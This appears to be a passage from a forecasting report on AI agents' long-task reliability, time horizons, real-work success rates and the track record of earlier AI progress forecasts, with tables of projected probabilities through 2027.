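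Zhao instead looks at repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, passing a one-hour task twice is as hard as passing a two-hour task once, so the horizon for passing both runs should be half the ordinary horizon. If the failure rate falls as the agent works, the second run returns it to the riskiest part of the task, and the horizon should shrink by more than half. In METR's data, the horizon shrank by less than half. The leading models' one-run horizons were typically about 1.3 times as long as their two-run horizons in the older release, and 1.4 times as long in the newer one.

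These estimates suggest that the failure rate rises during a task, but they rest on several untested assumptions, including that separate runs of the same task are independent once the task's difficulty is accounted for. In the newer data, the result also depends on which tasks are included. Nine of ten leading models showed a rising rate with reasonable confidence when Zhao used all the tasks, but none did when he used only those whose length METR had measured by timing people.

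Even a firm result could be because agents' errors compound as they work or because tasks that take people longer contain disproportionately harder problems. Better error recovery would lengthen agents' time horizons if errors compound, but harder problems would require more capable models. To distinguish between these explanations, Zhao proposes running agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task, with errors planted along the way.

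### Running the same task several times

Repeated runs also measure whether an agent that did a job once will do it again, which users care about directly. The measure pass^k is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all k runs. Zhao cites an October 2026 preprint in which Merlet Echavarría applied this measure to METR's data with k = 4. The 50% horizon for four successes out of four was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. At a constant failure rate, it would have been four times shorter.

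Failures are less random than Ord's model suggests, since agents mostly either succeed on every run of a task or fail on every run. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian, who report that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

METR's suite contained 19 software-engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

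Agreement between runs of the same task makes an agent more useful for repeated work than its average success rate suggests. Suppose an agent always passes a third of the tasks, never passes another third and passes the rest half the time, so its average success rate is 50%. If it passes one task four times out of four, the chance that it passes a fifth time is 97%. This helps a company that needs the same report every week, as long as the work doesn't change much. It doesn't help with a one-off job, because nobody knows in advance which third the task belongs to.

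### Marcus's objection to the 50% bar

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that unreliability is the main weakness of generative AI. In May 2026, he applied this argument to METR's chart in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. Claude Mythos had come close to exhausting the task suite, and some commentators had concluded that nobody could measure AI progress anymore. Marcus replied that Mythos had outgrown the chart only at a 50% success rate. He said there was still room for improvement at 80% and more at 95%, and that nobody had any data at 95% or 99%.

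The usual answer is that reliable performance has been improving just as fast. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that 80% horizons doubled every 204 days and 50% horizons every 207. If that continues, requiring 80% reliability only delays the arrival of an ability. The paper found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a gap of 2 to 2.6 doublings, so the delay would be 8 to 10 months at a four-month doubling time.

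This answer works well for an 80% success rate but poorly for 99%. The same paper says its dataset was too small to measure horizons with confidence at very high success rates such as 95%. Curves that fit the existing data equally well also give different horizons at those rates. Hamilton compared his curve with METR's on 14 models, and each fitted better on seven. The two curves give nearly the same horizons for success rates from 20% to 80%, but according to Ord, Hamilton's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as METR's. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the curves apart at failure rates near 0.01%.

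The 80% horizon has also grown less regularly than the two doubling times suggest. The Decoder noted that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about the same as older models', even though its 50% horizon was the longest METR had recorded. A forecaster who followed only the 50% chart that winter would have overestimated how much more dependable agents had become. The pause was short, and by spring Mythos had an 80% horizon of about four hours.

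Marcus is therefore right that the 50% chart doesn't show whether anyone can rely on an agent. But his argument gives no reason to expect agents to stay below the 80% bar for long, and most of the forecasts here use that bar.

### Simulated businesses and linked projects

Most of METR's tasks end in a single pass or fail. Some other benchmarks of long tasks give agents more room to recover. In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a vending-machine business over many simulated days, ordering stock and setting prices, and its score is the money it has at the end. A bad order costs money, but the agent can make up for it later, so one mistake doesn't have to ruin the run, whereas in the simple formula it does.

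A score in dollars has no natural pass mark, so to forecast whether agents will solve this kind of task, a forecaster has to choose one, such as the profit a competent person makes under the same rules. Average profit is a poor summary because one very profitable run can hide several bankruptcies. The share of runs that reach the pass mark is closer to what an owner would want to know.

Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase, from June 2026, links tasks together across projects that would last several weeks. This brings back the compounding problem at a larger scale. If a project has ten tasks, each depending on the one before, and an agent completes each with probability 90%, it finishes only about 35% of projects. Its success rate per task is above the 80% bar, but its success rate per project is far below it. A forecast about linked work should therefore specify whether it counts tasks or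 whole projects, and projects are the better choice if the client only wants the final result.

### A forecast by length and reliability

The best starting point is METR's November 2026 update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks is doubling every 3.6 months. This second-hand account doesn't give the success rate, but METR's headline figures normally use 50%. That suggests a 50% horizon of about 40 hours when Astra came out in September 2026. That release was almost 16 months before the end of 2027.

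The calculation below estimates the 80% horizon by dividing the 50% horizon by either 4 or 14, roughly the lowest and highest ratios among the five models above. This assumes that the ratio stays the same until the end of 2027.

| Doubling time | 50% horizon at the end of 2027 | 80% horizon at the end of 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | about 630 hours | 45 to 160 hours |
| 7 months | about 190 hours | 14 to 48 hours |

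The forecast for the 99% horizon depends heavily on which curve is used. Starting from a 50% horizon of 40 hours, Ord's original model gives a 99% horizon of 35 minutes today and between about 3 and 9 hours at the end of 2027. Hamilton's curve with κ = 0.6 gives about 2 minutes today and between 10 and 33 minutes then. All five AI models fell short of Ord's prediction at 80%, so Hamilton's lower range deserves more weight.

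These estimates give the following rough probabilities that a public model will reach each success rate by 31 December 2027. They apply to software tasks that come with full instructions and an automatic check.

| Time a skilled person needs | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One hour | already reached | 97% | 25% |
| One working day (8 hours) | already reached | 90% | 5% |
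| One working week (40 hours) | 95% | 65% | 1% |
| One working month (160 hours) | 80% | 15% | below 1% |

Whether agents will complete tasks that take a person a working week with 80% reliability is the hardest outcome to forecast. If the length of task they can complete doubles every four months, they will reach that level whichever estimate of the ratio between the 50% and 80% time horizons is right. If it doubles every seven months, they will reach it only if the ratio stays near four. The probabilities should be lower for tasks with many irreversible steps, because the agents in METR's tests could usually try again after a mistake.

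Agents may also reach a 99% success rate on tasks of some lengths without anyone being able to show it. METR estimates that a test for 99% reliability needs roughly 300 tasks, so a test of week-long tasks alone would contain about 12,000 hours of human work.

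## Work that depends on judgement and has no quick check

The chances given above for long software tasks assume full instructions and an automatic check. Much professional work has neither. A research director who picks one of ten ideas to fund for a year won't know until the year is over whether it was a good choice, and colleagues may still disagree about it then. A company can't train a model by rewarding thousands of good decisions of this kind, because nobody can tell quickly which ones were good.

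Gains in coding could still carry over to work that depends on judgement. A model that gets better at tracing a software fault may also get better at finding the weak step in an argument, because both require following a long chain of reasoning. Epoch AI leaves open whether the speed-up it found in programming and mathematics extends to tasks whose answers are harder to verify. To test this, researchers have to give agents such tasks and ask people to grade the results. That is slow and expensive, so there is much less evidence than for coding.

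### Designing tests and grading arguments

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes two tasks of this kind, both relevant to automating AI research. In the first, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers score the designs. A good evaluation has to measure something that matters, stay hard for the next generation of models and resist cheating. Flaws in an evaluation may take months to find. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro for five months before it found that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

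Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Newsroom America doesn't define the bar, but both statements can be true if the bar is competent work and "useful" means that METR would want to run the evaluation. Most likely, models improved noticeably within a year and the best designs are still around the minimum standard.

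The strength of the zero as evidence depends on how many designs METR scored. If it scored ten, the true share of useful designs could still be as high as 26%, but if it scored 50, the share would be below 6%. Either way, models would be far from producing useful designs 80% of the time, and one step on a verbal scale is too little to fit a trend to. By the end of 2027, agents will probably produce some evaluations that METR wants to use, but the chance that four out of five reach that standard is perhaps 15%.

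In the second task, models score philosophical arguments. In September, METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release on five tasks, including a similar one drawn from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026). This public dataset pairs short texts that defend a position with critiques of them, on topics such as ethics, decision theory and politics. It contains 951 critiques rated by human experts. The experts judged how central the attacked point is to the position, how successful the attack is, whether the claims are correct, how clear the writing is and how much of the text is irrelevant, and gave each critique an overall rating.

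A model's score depends on how well it predicts these ratings. One scoring method checks whether the model ranks two critiques of the same position in the same order as the experts. The other checks how far each rating is from theirs. Suppose the experts give one critique 80 out of 100 and another 30, while a model gives them 90 and 70. The model ranks the two correctly but rates the weaker one 40 points too high.

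Experts disagree with one another, so perfect agreement is an unreasonable target. A fairer standard is how closely one expert's ratings match another's. Newsroom America reported that models fell short of human performance in METR's November results.

Rating philosophical arguments will probably be solved sooner than evaluation design. Once experts have rated a set of arguments, a computer can compare a model's ratings with theirs in seconds, so a company could pay for many more ratings and train on them. A model trained this way might learn what a particular group of experts likes without becoming better at philosophy. Agents have about a 70% chance of matching the human standard by the end of 2027, but matching it wouldn't be evidence that they can write good arguments of their own.

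Matt Putz of METR expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for tasks that are hard to verify. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fall short on them. He said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

### Carrying out a research project

Suppose researchers give an agent the question for a whole paper. The agent does all the engineering, but the researchers reject the result. A benchmark that checked only whether the code ran would count this as a success.

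OpenAI's researchers say that people supply most of the ideas and agents help carry them out. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports on interviews about where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

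These are recollections from staff at a company that sells the agent, and people may remember good ideas as their own. Still, the change between the two models fits METR's finding that judgement is improving from a low level. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. Others complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce poor work that needs close review before anyone builds on it.

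Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 more bluntly describes the model as far from able to substitute for the company's research scientists and engineers. Anthropic has a commercial reason to present its models as capable, which makes the admission more credible. But it also has a reason to be modest in a safety document, because a model that could replace its researchers would call for stricter precautions.

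### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's figures for its own researchers' requests are the largest body of evidence on agents doing real work. Its November report gives success rates for different kinds of task, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* adds two more from the same data:

| Kind of task | Share that agents completed on their own |
| --- | --- |
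| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

Agents answered most technical questions successfully, though these often have no automatic check. They failed on three quarters of the inference code work, where a computer can test whether the code gives the right output and how fast it runs. This is surprising if agents are best at work that a computer can check. The broader categories show the same pattern. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October.

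Differences in the tasks' length and difficulty probably explain part of this. Answering a question may take a person ten minutes, while inference code has to fit into a large private system that the model has never seen. A researcher can also check an answer quickly by reading it, even though no computer does the checking. The hardest work to forecast is therefore work that neither a computer nor an informed person can judge quickly, and these figures include little of it. In September, OpenAI reported that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote.

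OpenAI's September success rate also excludes sessions whose outcome was uncertain. The company used an AI system to classify researchers' sessions with agents. If 40 sessions clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The uncertain share may be small for debugging, but it could include nearly every session spent choosing a research direction.

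OpenAI's September post reported that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own, so they are closer to this report's definition of "solved" and shouldn't be joined to the September series.

Extending the rise in the unaided success rates between March and October 2026 for another year, in log-odds, gives these figures:

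| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 | October 2027 at the same slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 84% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 83% |

The two projected rates are suspiciously close. In October 2026, agents did 11 points worse on the longer tasks, but if both trend lines continued past December 2027, agents would do better on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. That is hard to believe, so the steeper line, for the longer tasks, will probably flatten. If the success rate on the longer tasks rose only as fast as the rate on the shorter ones, it would reach 76% in October 2027.

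A bigger problem, which OpenAI warns about, is that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Suppose, as an extreme case, that agents complete 60% of one kind of task and 15% of another in both March and October. If the easier kind grows from 20% of requests to 70% over that time, the overall success rate rises from 24% to about 47% without any improvement in the agents. The real agents did improve, as their benchmark scores show, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the actual rise came from researchers choosing more suitable tasks.

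Researchers' choices can also hide progress. If they hand over harder work whenever agents get better, the success rate could stay near 50% for years. Researchers at OpenAI seem to be doing this, since the company reported in September that they were delegating longer and higher-level tasks more often. A rate that levels off in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that agents had stopped improving. OpenAI could solve both problems by saving a random sample of requests from one month and running every new model on it.

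Agents can be useful even with a low success rate, because a failed attempt may take only a few minutes of a researcher's time. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. But some failures look like successes, and TechRadar notes that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

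On a fixed sample of such requests, agents have roughly an even chance of completing 80% of the two-to-four-hour tasks by the end of 2027, and perhaps a one-in-three chance of doing the same for the four-to-eight-hour tasks. Both chances would be much lower for a sample of high-level planning decisions.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks forecasters rely far too much on benchmarks. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he argues that automatic scoring leads benchmark designers to choose clear-cut tasks over the messier ones found in real work. As evidence, he cites the 80% horizons in the companies' internal data, which are much shorter than those the ECI and METR's chart imply.

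Naam's internal figure for OpenAI already allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He also accepts that benchmark tasks take people longer, because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and someone who already knows the code might be up to ten times as fast.

The table shows how much of the gap this last point could explain, and how many months agents would need to close the remaining gap if horizons doubled every four months.

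| | OpenAI | Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% horizon from internal data | 16 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 80% horizon implied by benchmarks | about 9 hours | about 6 hours |
| Gap | 33 times (20 months) | 41 times (21 months) |
| Gap if insiders are 3 times as fast | 11 times (14 months) | 14 times (15 months) |
| Gap if insiders are 10 times as fast | 3.3 times (7 months) | 4.1 times (8 months) |

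Familiarity with the code could therefore account for most of the gap, but a tenfold correction is probably too large. OpenAI's September post estimates how long "a human" would take, without specifying whether that person already knows the code. If the estimates are for a newcomer, no correction is needed.

The benchmark side of the comparison is also uncertain. METR's original chart ends with Claude Mythos Preview, so Naam had to estimate newer models' horizons from their ECI scores. Mythos had a measured 80% horizon of about four hours, 15 times OpenAI's internal figure. That ratio understates the gap because OpenAI's researchers were using newer models by October, but much of the 33-fold gap still depends on extrapolation. ErnestScribbler also found that a systematic error in human completion times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. This error overlaps with the correction for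 familiarity, so multiplying the two would count the overlap twice.

Naam's second claim, that the gap keeps growing, matters more for a forecast. If agents on real work stayed 20 months behind the benchmarks, a forecaster could add 20 months to the date from a benchmark projection, but no fixed delay would be enough if they were falling further behind. OpenAI's 80% horizon did grow slowly in 2026, but the 50% horizon estimated from the same data doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than METR's four months.

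The gap is large, but it is not clearly widening at every success rate. For company work that resembles the benchmark tasks, it is reasonable to allow for a delay of 7 to 20 months. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite, and that people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

### What METR's tasks leave out

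Nathan Witkin goes further than Naam, arguing that we can learn almost nothing from METR's chart about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers, partly because its tasks are so unrealistic. He takes much of his evidence from METR, whose 2025 paper listed five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones.

All five would matter to an agent moving a shop's customer records to a new database:

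| How METR's tasks differ | What the agent would face in the shop |
| --- | --- |
| A computer can score every task | Someone has to decide which of two conflicting addresses is right, and no test contains the answer |
| The agent doesn't deal with other agents | Sales staff and the accountant want different things from the new system |
| Few tasks limit resources | The shop can close its systems for only one night |
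| Few tasks punish a single mistake | Deleted records may be gone for good |
| The environment changes little unless the agent acts | New orders arrive during the move |

METR suggests that the first two differences make its tasks easier than real work, because automatic scoring leaves less room for value judgements, and coordinating with others probably adds difficulty. The other three differences probably make its tasks easier too. An agent that completes 80% of METR's tasks of a given length will therefore probably complete a smaller share of jobs like the shop's.

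This is a strong argument against reading a time horizon as the length of job an agent can take over, but a weaker one against using the trend. METR also rated how messy its tasks were and found that agents did worse on the messier ones but improved on them at a similar rate. If that holds for real jobs, messiness delays agents without stopping their progress. But even METR's messiest tasks were much tidier than a real research project, so the finding doesn't establish how agents progress on work that messy.

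The delay can also vary widely between kinds of work. In its January note on the limits of time horizons, METR reported that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, while horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception. If horizons double every four months, that gap amounts to a delay of 21 to 27 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. These comparisons used older models, and agents have since improved a lot at computer use, but they show why a horizon from one field is a poor starting point for another.

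Task length is sometimes the wrong measure of difficulty. According to METR's note, a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance programming jobs, even though price should roughly reflect the hours of work involved. METR's researcher couldn't explain the result. For work like this, a forecaster needs success rates on the jobs themselves.

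### Whole paid jobs

Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 use paid work as tasks and rely on human graders. *GDPval* (OpenAI, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or a care plan. The tasks take people about seven hours on average. Other professionals from the same occupation compared the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

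Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for GPT-5.2. Today's leading models are very probably above 80%, but that wouldn't mean they had solved the tasks under the definition used here. Graders may prefer a model's work even if it needs corrections before anyone can use it, and they may choose an expert's version that is only slightly better than acceptable work from the model.

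The tasks also leave out much of the judgement in these jobs. The model receives the instructions and reference files at the start and produces one version. It doesn't have to find out what a client really wants, notice that the request is a mistake, or revise the work after criticism.

The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is a harder test made up of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers about 29 hours on average. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

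The scores of 47.6% and 2.5% come from models of the same generation, so most of the difference must come from the tests. The freelance projects are about four times as long. Many also require the agent to produce video, drawings or three-dimensional models, and agents at the time were poor at checking such work visually. A low score on the index therefore doesn't necessarily reflect poor judgement, because an agent with excellent judgement would still fail if it couldn't open the right design program.

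To rise from its launch level to 80% by the end of 2027, the score would have to gain an average of 0.19 in log-odds a month for 26 months. That is faster than the best scores rose on SWE-bench Verified in the year to August 2025, but slower than they rose over eight months on SWE-bench Pro. At the common rate of 0.14 a month, the score would be about 15% in December 2026 and 49% a year later. At half that rate, it would be 14% at the end of 2027.

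If the latest score in December 2026 is well below about 15%, progress on freelance projects is falling behind progress on coding benchmarks, and the forecast should start from the lower score and use a lower slope. Even from 15%, reaching 80% within a year would take nearly twice the common rate of improvement. Agents have about a 10% chance of completing 80% of these projects to a client's satisfaction by the end of 2027. The chance that professionals would accept 80% of shorter, fully specified documents, like those in GDPval, without corrections is closer to 60%.

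## How accurate earlier forecasts were

All the probabilities given so far depend on trends and judgement, and either could make them consistently too high or too low. By December 2026, enough forecasts have reached their target dates to check for this.

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked 421 people to predict AI progress over the coming year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results. Half of the respondents thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so the group leaned towards expecting fast progress.

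A few months later, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presented a scenario of how AI might advance to superintelligence, with dated figures that readers could check. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, has since graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). In January 2026, Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, made forecasts for that year.

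Two other forecasts concern how much AI speeds up AI research. According to Zvi, who writes thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that in August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November.

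| Forecaster and date | Prediction | Result | Forecast was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Digest survey, turn of 2025 | RE-Bench (machine-learning research) at 1.1 by the end of 2025, where 1 is the human baseline | 1.13 | about right |
| same | SWE-bench Verified at 88% | 80.9% | too high |
| same | Cybench (security contests) at 62% | 82% | too low |
| same | OSWorld at 60% | 72.6% | too low |
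| same | FrontierMath at 40% | 40.7% | about right |
| same | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI revenue at $16 billion a year | $30.4 billion | too low |
| same | 2% of Americans name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.6% | too high |
| Statistical model, 2025 | best agents at 85% on SWE-bench Verified by early 2026 | 80.9% | slightly too high |
| same | agents in simple harnesses at 55% | 65% by July 2025 | too low |
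| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified at 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | too high |
| same | OpenAI revenue at $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | about $20 billion | slightly too low |
| same | leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 | too early |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | about 40 hours by September | too low |
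| Greenblatt, for 2026 | AI research sped up 1.15 to 1.3 times | about 2 times at Anthropic, plausibly 1.3 to 3 | probably too low |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | under 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times by November | about 1.7 times, going by METR's estimate | probably too low |

The 40-hour horizon comes from a second-hand account of METR's newer tasks, so it isn't perfectly comparable with Cotra's forecast. But within about two months, Cotra had decided that her software forecasts were much too conservative. Her low-end expectation for mathematics was that an AI would solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Her *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several systems got perfect scores on the whole contest in July. She marked a harder prediction, that an AI would write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch, as ambiguous. Agents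 had proved new results by then, but some people doubted that the agents could explain those results well enough to write the paper.

### A forecast in two steps

The statistical model in the table predicts a benchmark score in two steps. It first predicts a general measure of ability, then estimates the score an AI model of that ability would get. A one-step model would predict the score directly from release dates or the computing power used in training. The general measure can be an Elo rating, calculated as in chess from comparisons between pairs of AI models, or the single number that best summarises an AI model's results on many benchmarks.

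Projections from the Epoch Capabilities Index are two-step forecasts of the same kind.

Forecasters can test both kinds of model on past data. They choose a cutoff date, fit the model only to systems released before it, and compare its predictions with the scores of later systems. The 2025 forecasting study evaluated six approaches before making its projections.

The two projections for SWE-bench Verified differ by 30 points because they assume different amounts of effort to get the best out of each model. The high projection was about four points above the best score published by February 2026. The low one was already out of date in July 2025, because it was extrapolated from older agents' results, which could not show how well newer agents would do in simple harnesses.

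### How AI 2027 scored itself

AI Futures Project compared actual progress in 2025 with its AI 2027 scenario. It estimated that, overall, progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

That figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. The individual predictions average 75%, with a median of 84%. But seven of the 15 were about computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule, so the AI Futures Project averaged by category instead, which gave 58–66%. Averaging by category is better for forecasting what agents can do, because a company can buy chips on schedule and still fall behind on capabilities.

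METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from AI Futures Project's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the project had published, which contained an error. The 0.66 figure is the fairer measure of the forecast's accuracy because readers in 2025 could only use the published curve.

The central trajectory puts the 80% horizon at about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of this month, December 2026. GPT-6 Astra's reported 50% horizon of 40 hours suggests an 80% horizon of 3 to 10 hours in September, based on the ratios measured for earlier models. Even if the 80% horizon has doubled since then, it would be at most 20 hours, a sixth of the forecast.

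The AI 2027 scenario predicted that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%. How much of the predicted gain they achieved depends on the starting score. AI Futures Project starts from 72%, so agents gained 2.5 of the predicted 13 points. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* puts the best score when the scenario was published at around 65%, so they gained about half of the predicted 20 points. By June 2026 the best score was 95.0%, so agents reached 85% at most about a year late.

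*Checking in on AI-2027* gives a more favorable assessment, finding that the predictions for August 2025 came true in September. It relies partly on OSWorld-Verified, but the scenario used the original OSWorld. The high score it cites also came from a system that chose among ten attempts, which would not count under a one-attempt rule. It is therefore too generous to conclude that the predictions about agents in general were only weeks late.

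AI Futures Project rated most of the scenario's descriptions as on track, including its picture of agents in 2025 as impressive but unreliable. Such descriptions are easier to satisfy than numerical forecasts. The group also points out that 2027 was its single most likely year for superhuman AI, and that its median dates, by which it thought the chance was 50%, were later. The most likely year can come well before the median when the forecast has a long tail of later dates.

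### Do forecasters underestimate benchmarks?

The AI Digest survey only modestly supports the common claim that forecasters underestimate progress on benchmarks that a computer can score. The median forecast was too low on four of the five benchmarks, but the errors on RE-Bench and FrontierMath were trivial. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the results averaged 6.6 points above the forecasts, and nearly all of that difference came from Cybench and OSWorld.

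Forecasters most clearly underestimated progress on Cybench. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents gave and found two likely causes. Some assumed that the tasks were hard without extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because those scores would attract scrutiny. On OSWorld, the cautious forecasters thought models were too weak at reading a screen, but agents could do many of the tasks without using the graphical interface. An update in July 2025, after the forecasts were made, also changed most of OSWorld's tasks.

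SWE-bench Verified was an exception to the pattern, because the survey, the statistical model and *AI 2027* all forecast too high a score. Survey respondents argued that companies were working hard on the benchmark and that scores rise quickly through the middle of the range. Both claims were true, but agents hadn't reached 88% by December. They reached it within the next six months.

A recent jump in scores can also distort forecasts. Survey respondents who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model forecast a FrontierMath score about 30% below the eventual result. The announcement raised the best score from 2% to about 24%, and the median of later answers was about 10% too high. The final median of 40% was close to the result partly because these two errors offset each other. In Epoch AI's own test, o3 scored at most 18.7%, so the starting score that respondents saw was also too high.

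The forecasts for 2026 support the pattern more strongly. Cotra predicted too short a horizon, and agents passed 50% on ARC-AGI-3 about a month earlier than a line through the previous scores implied. A forecaster should therefore lean slightly towards faster progress on tasks that a computer can check, except on benchmarks where agents already score above 70%.

### Do they overestimate effects on real work?

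Forecasters have overestimated AI's real-world effects less consistently than is commonly believed. Survey respondents expected AI companies to earn about half as much as they did. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, when it actually grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

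*AI 2027* also slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, but it was too high on how much AI would speed up software research in 2025. AI Futures Project attributes this mainly to overestimating the speed-up that already existed when it wrote the scenario. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report on Anthropic that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario had thus gone from too high to too low on closely related measures in less than a year.

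Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* forecast is too optimistic by a factor of more than 100 about the length of real research tasks that agents can complete with 80% reliability. If that length doubles every four months, a factor of 100 is a little over two years of progress. Allowing a factor of ten for people's familiarity with the code would still leave at least half of that gap unexplained.

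These results can all be true. An agent that needs help on most long tasks may still be worth paying for, because a person can step in and fix its mistakes. That raises revenue, and may speed up research, without raising the success rate for unaided work. The evidence that forecasters overestimated progress is strongest for unaided work, which is what determines whether agents have solved a task.

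The speed-up in research is also uncertain, and Greenblatt may have been right about OpenAI but wrong about Anthropic. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's main one, found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress. OpenAI's own ECI figures, at about 1.2 times Epoch AI's trend, are within Greenblatt's range. For Anthropic, even the low end of METR's range reaches the top of Greenblatt's.

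### Scoring a forecast

The usual way to score a forecast that gives a probability is the Brier score. If p is the probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

(p − o)²

averaged over all the questions. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings in several areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up, so the score is

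(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 = 0.26

This score is slightly worse than answering 50% each time would have earned. The weapons question accounted for almost all of the penalty, because many respondents doubted that models could give useful help to people with only basic training. Three questions are too few to judge a forecaster, but they show how much a confident mistake worsens the score.

Forecasts without probabilities are harder to score. The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018. It counts 33 hits, 23 misses and 13 partial hits. Leaving out the partial ones, 59% came true. If the report had given each of those 56 predictions a 90% chance, its Brier score would be

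(33 × 0.10² + 23 × 0.90²) / 56 = 0.34

A second forecaster who gave each prediction a 60% chance would score 0.24. The predictions and outcomes are the same in both cases, but the second forecaster estimates more accurately how often the predictions fail. The predictions are deliberately bold, so a hit rate of 59% doesn't mean the report is barely better than a coin toss.

The State of AI Report finds that its failed predictions have more often been wrong about timing than about direction. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year. This had not happened by the deadline, so the prediction counted as a miss, but it came true later.

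### Widening an interval

A forecast of a score should come with a range, often an 80% interval, which should contain the result four times out of five. The survey respondents did well at this on benchmarks. Their 80% intervals contained the result 81% of the time across all five benchmarks, including 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 70% on Cybench. Only a minority of respondents gave usable intervals, and they may have been the more careful ones.

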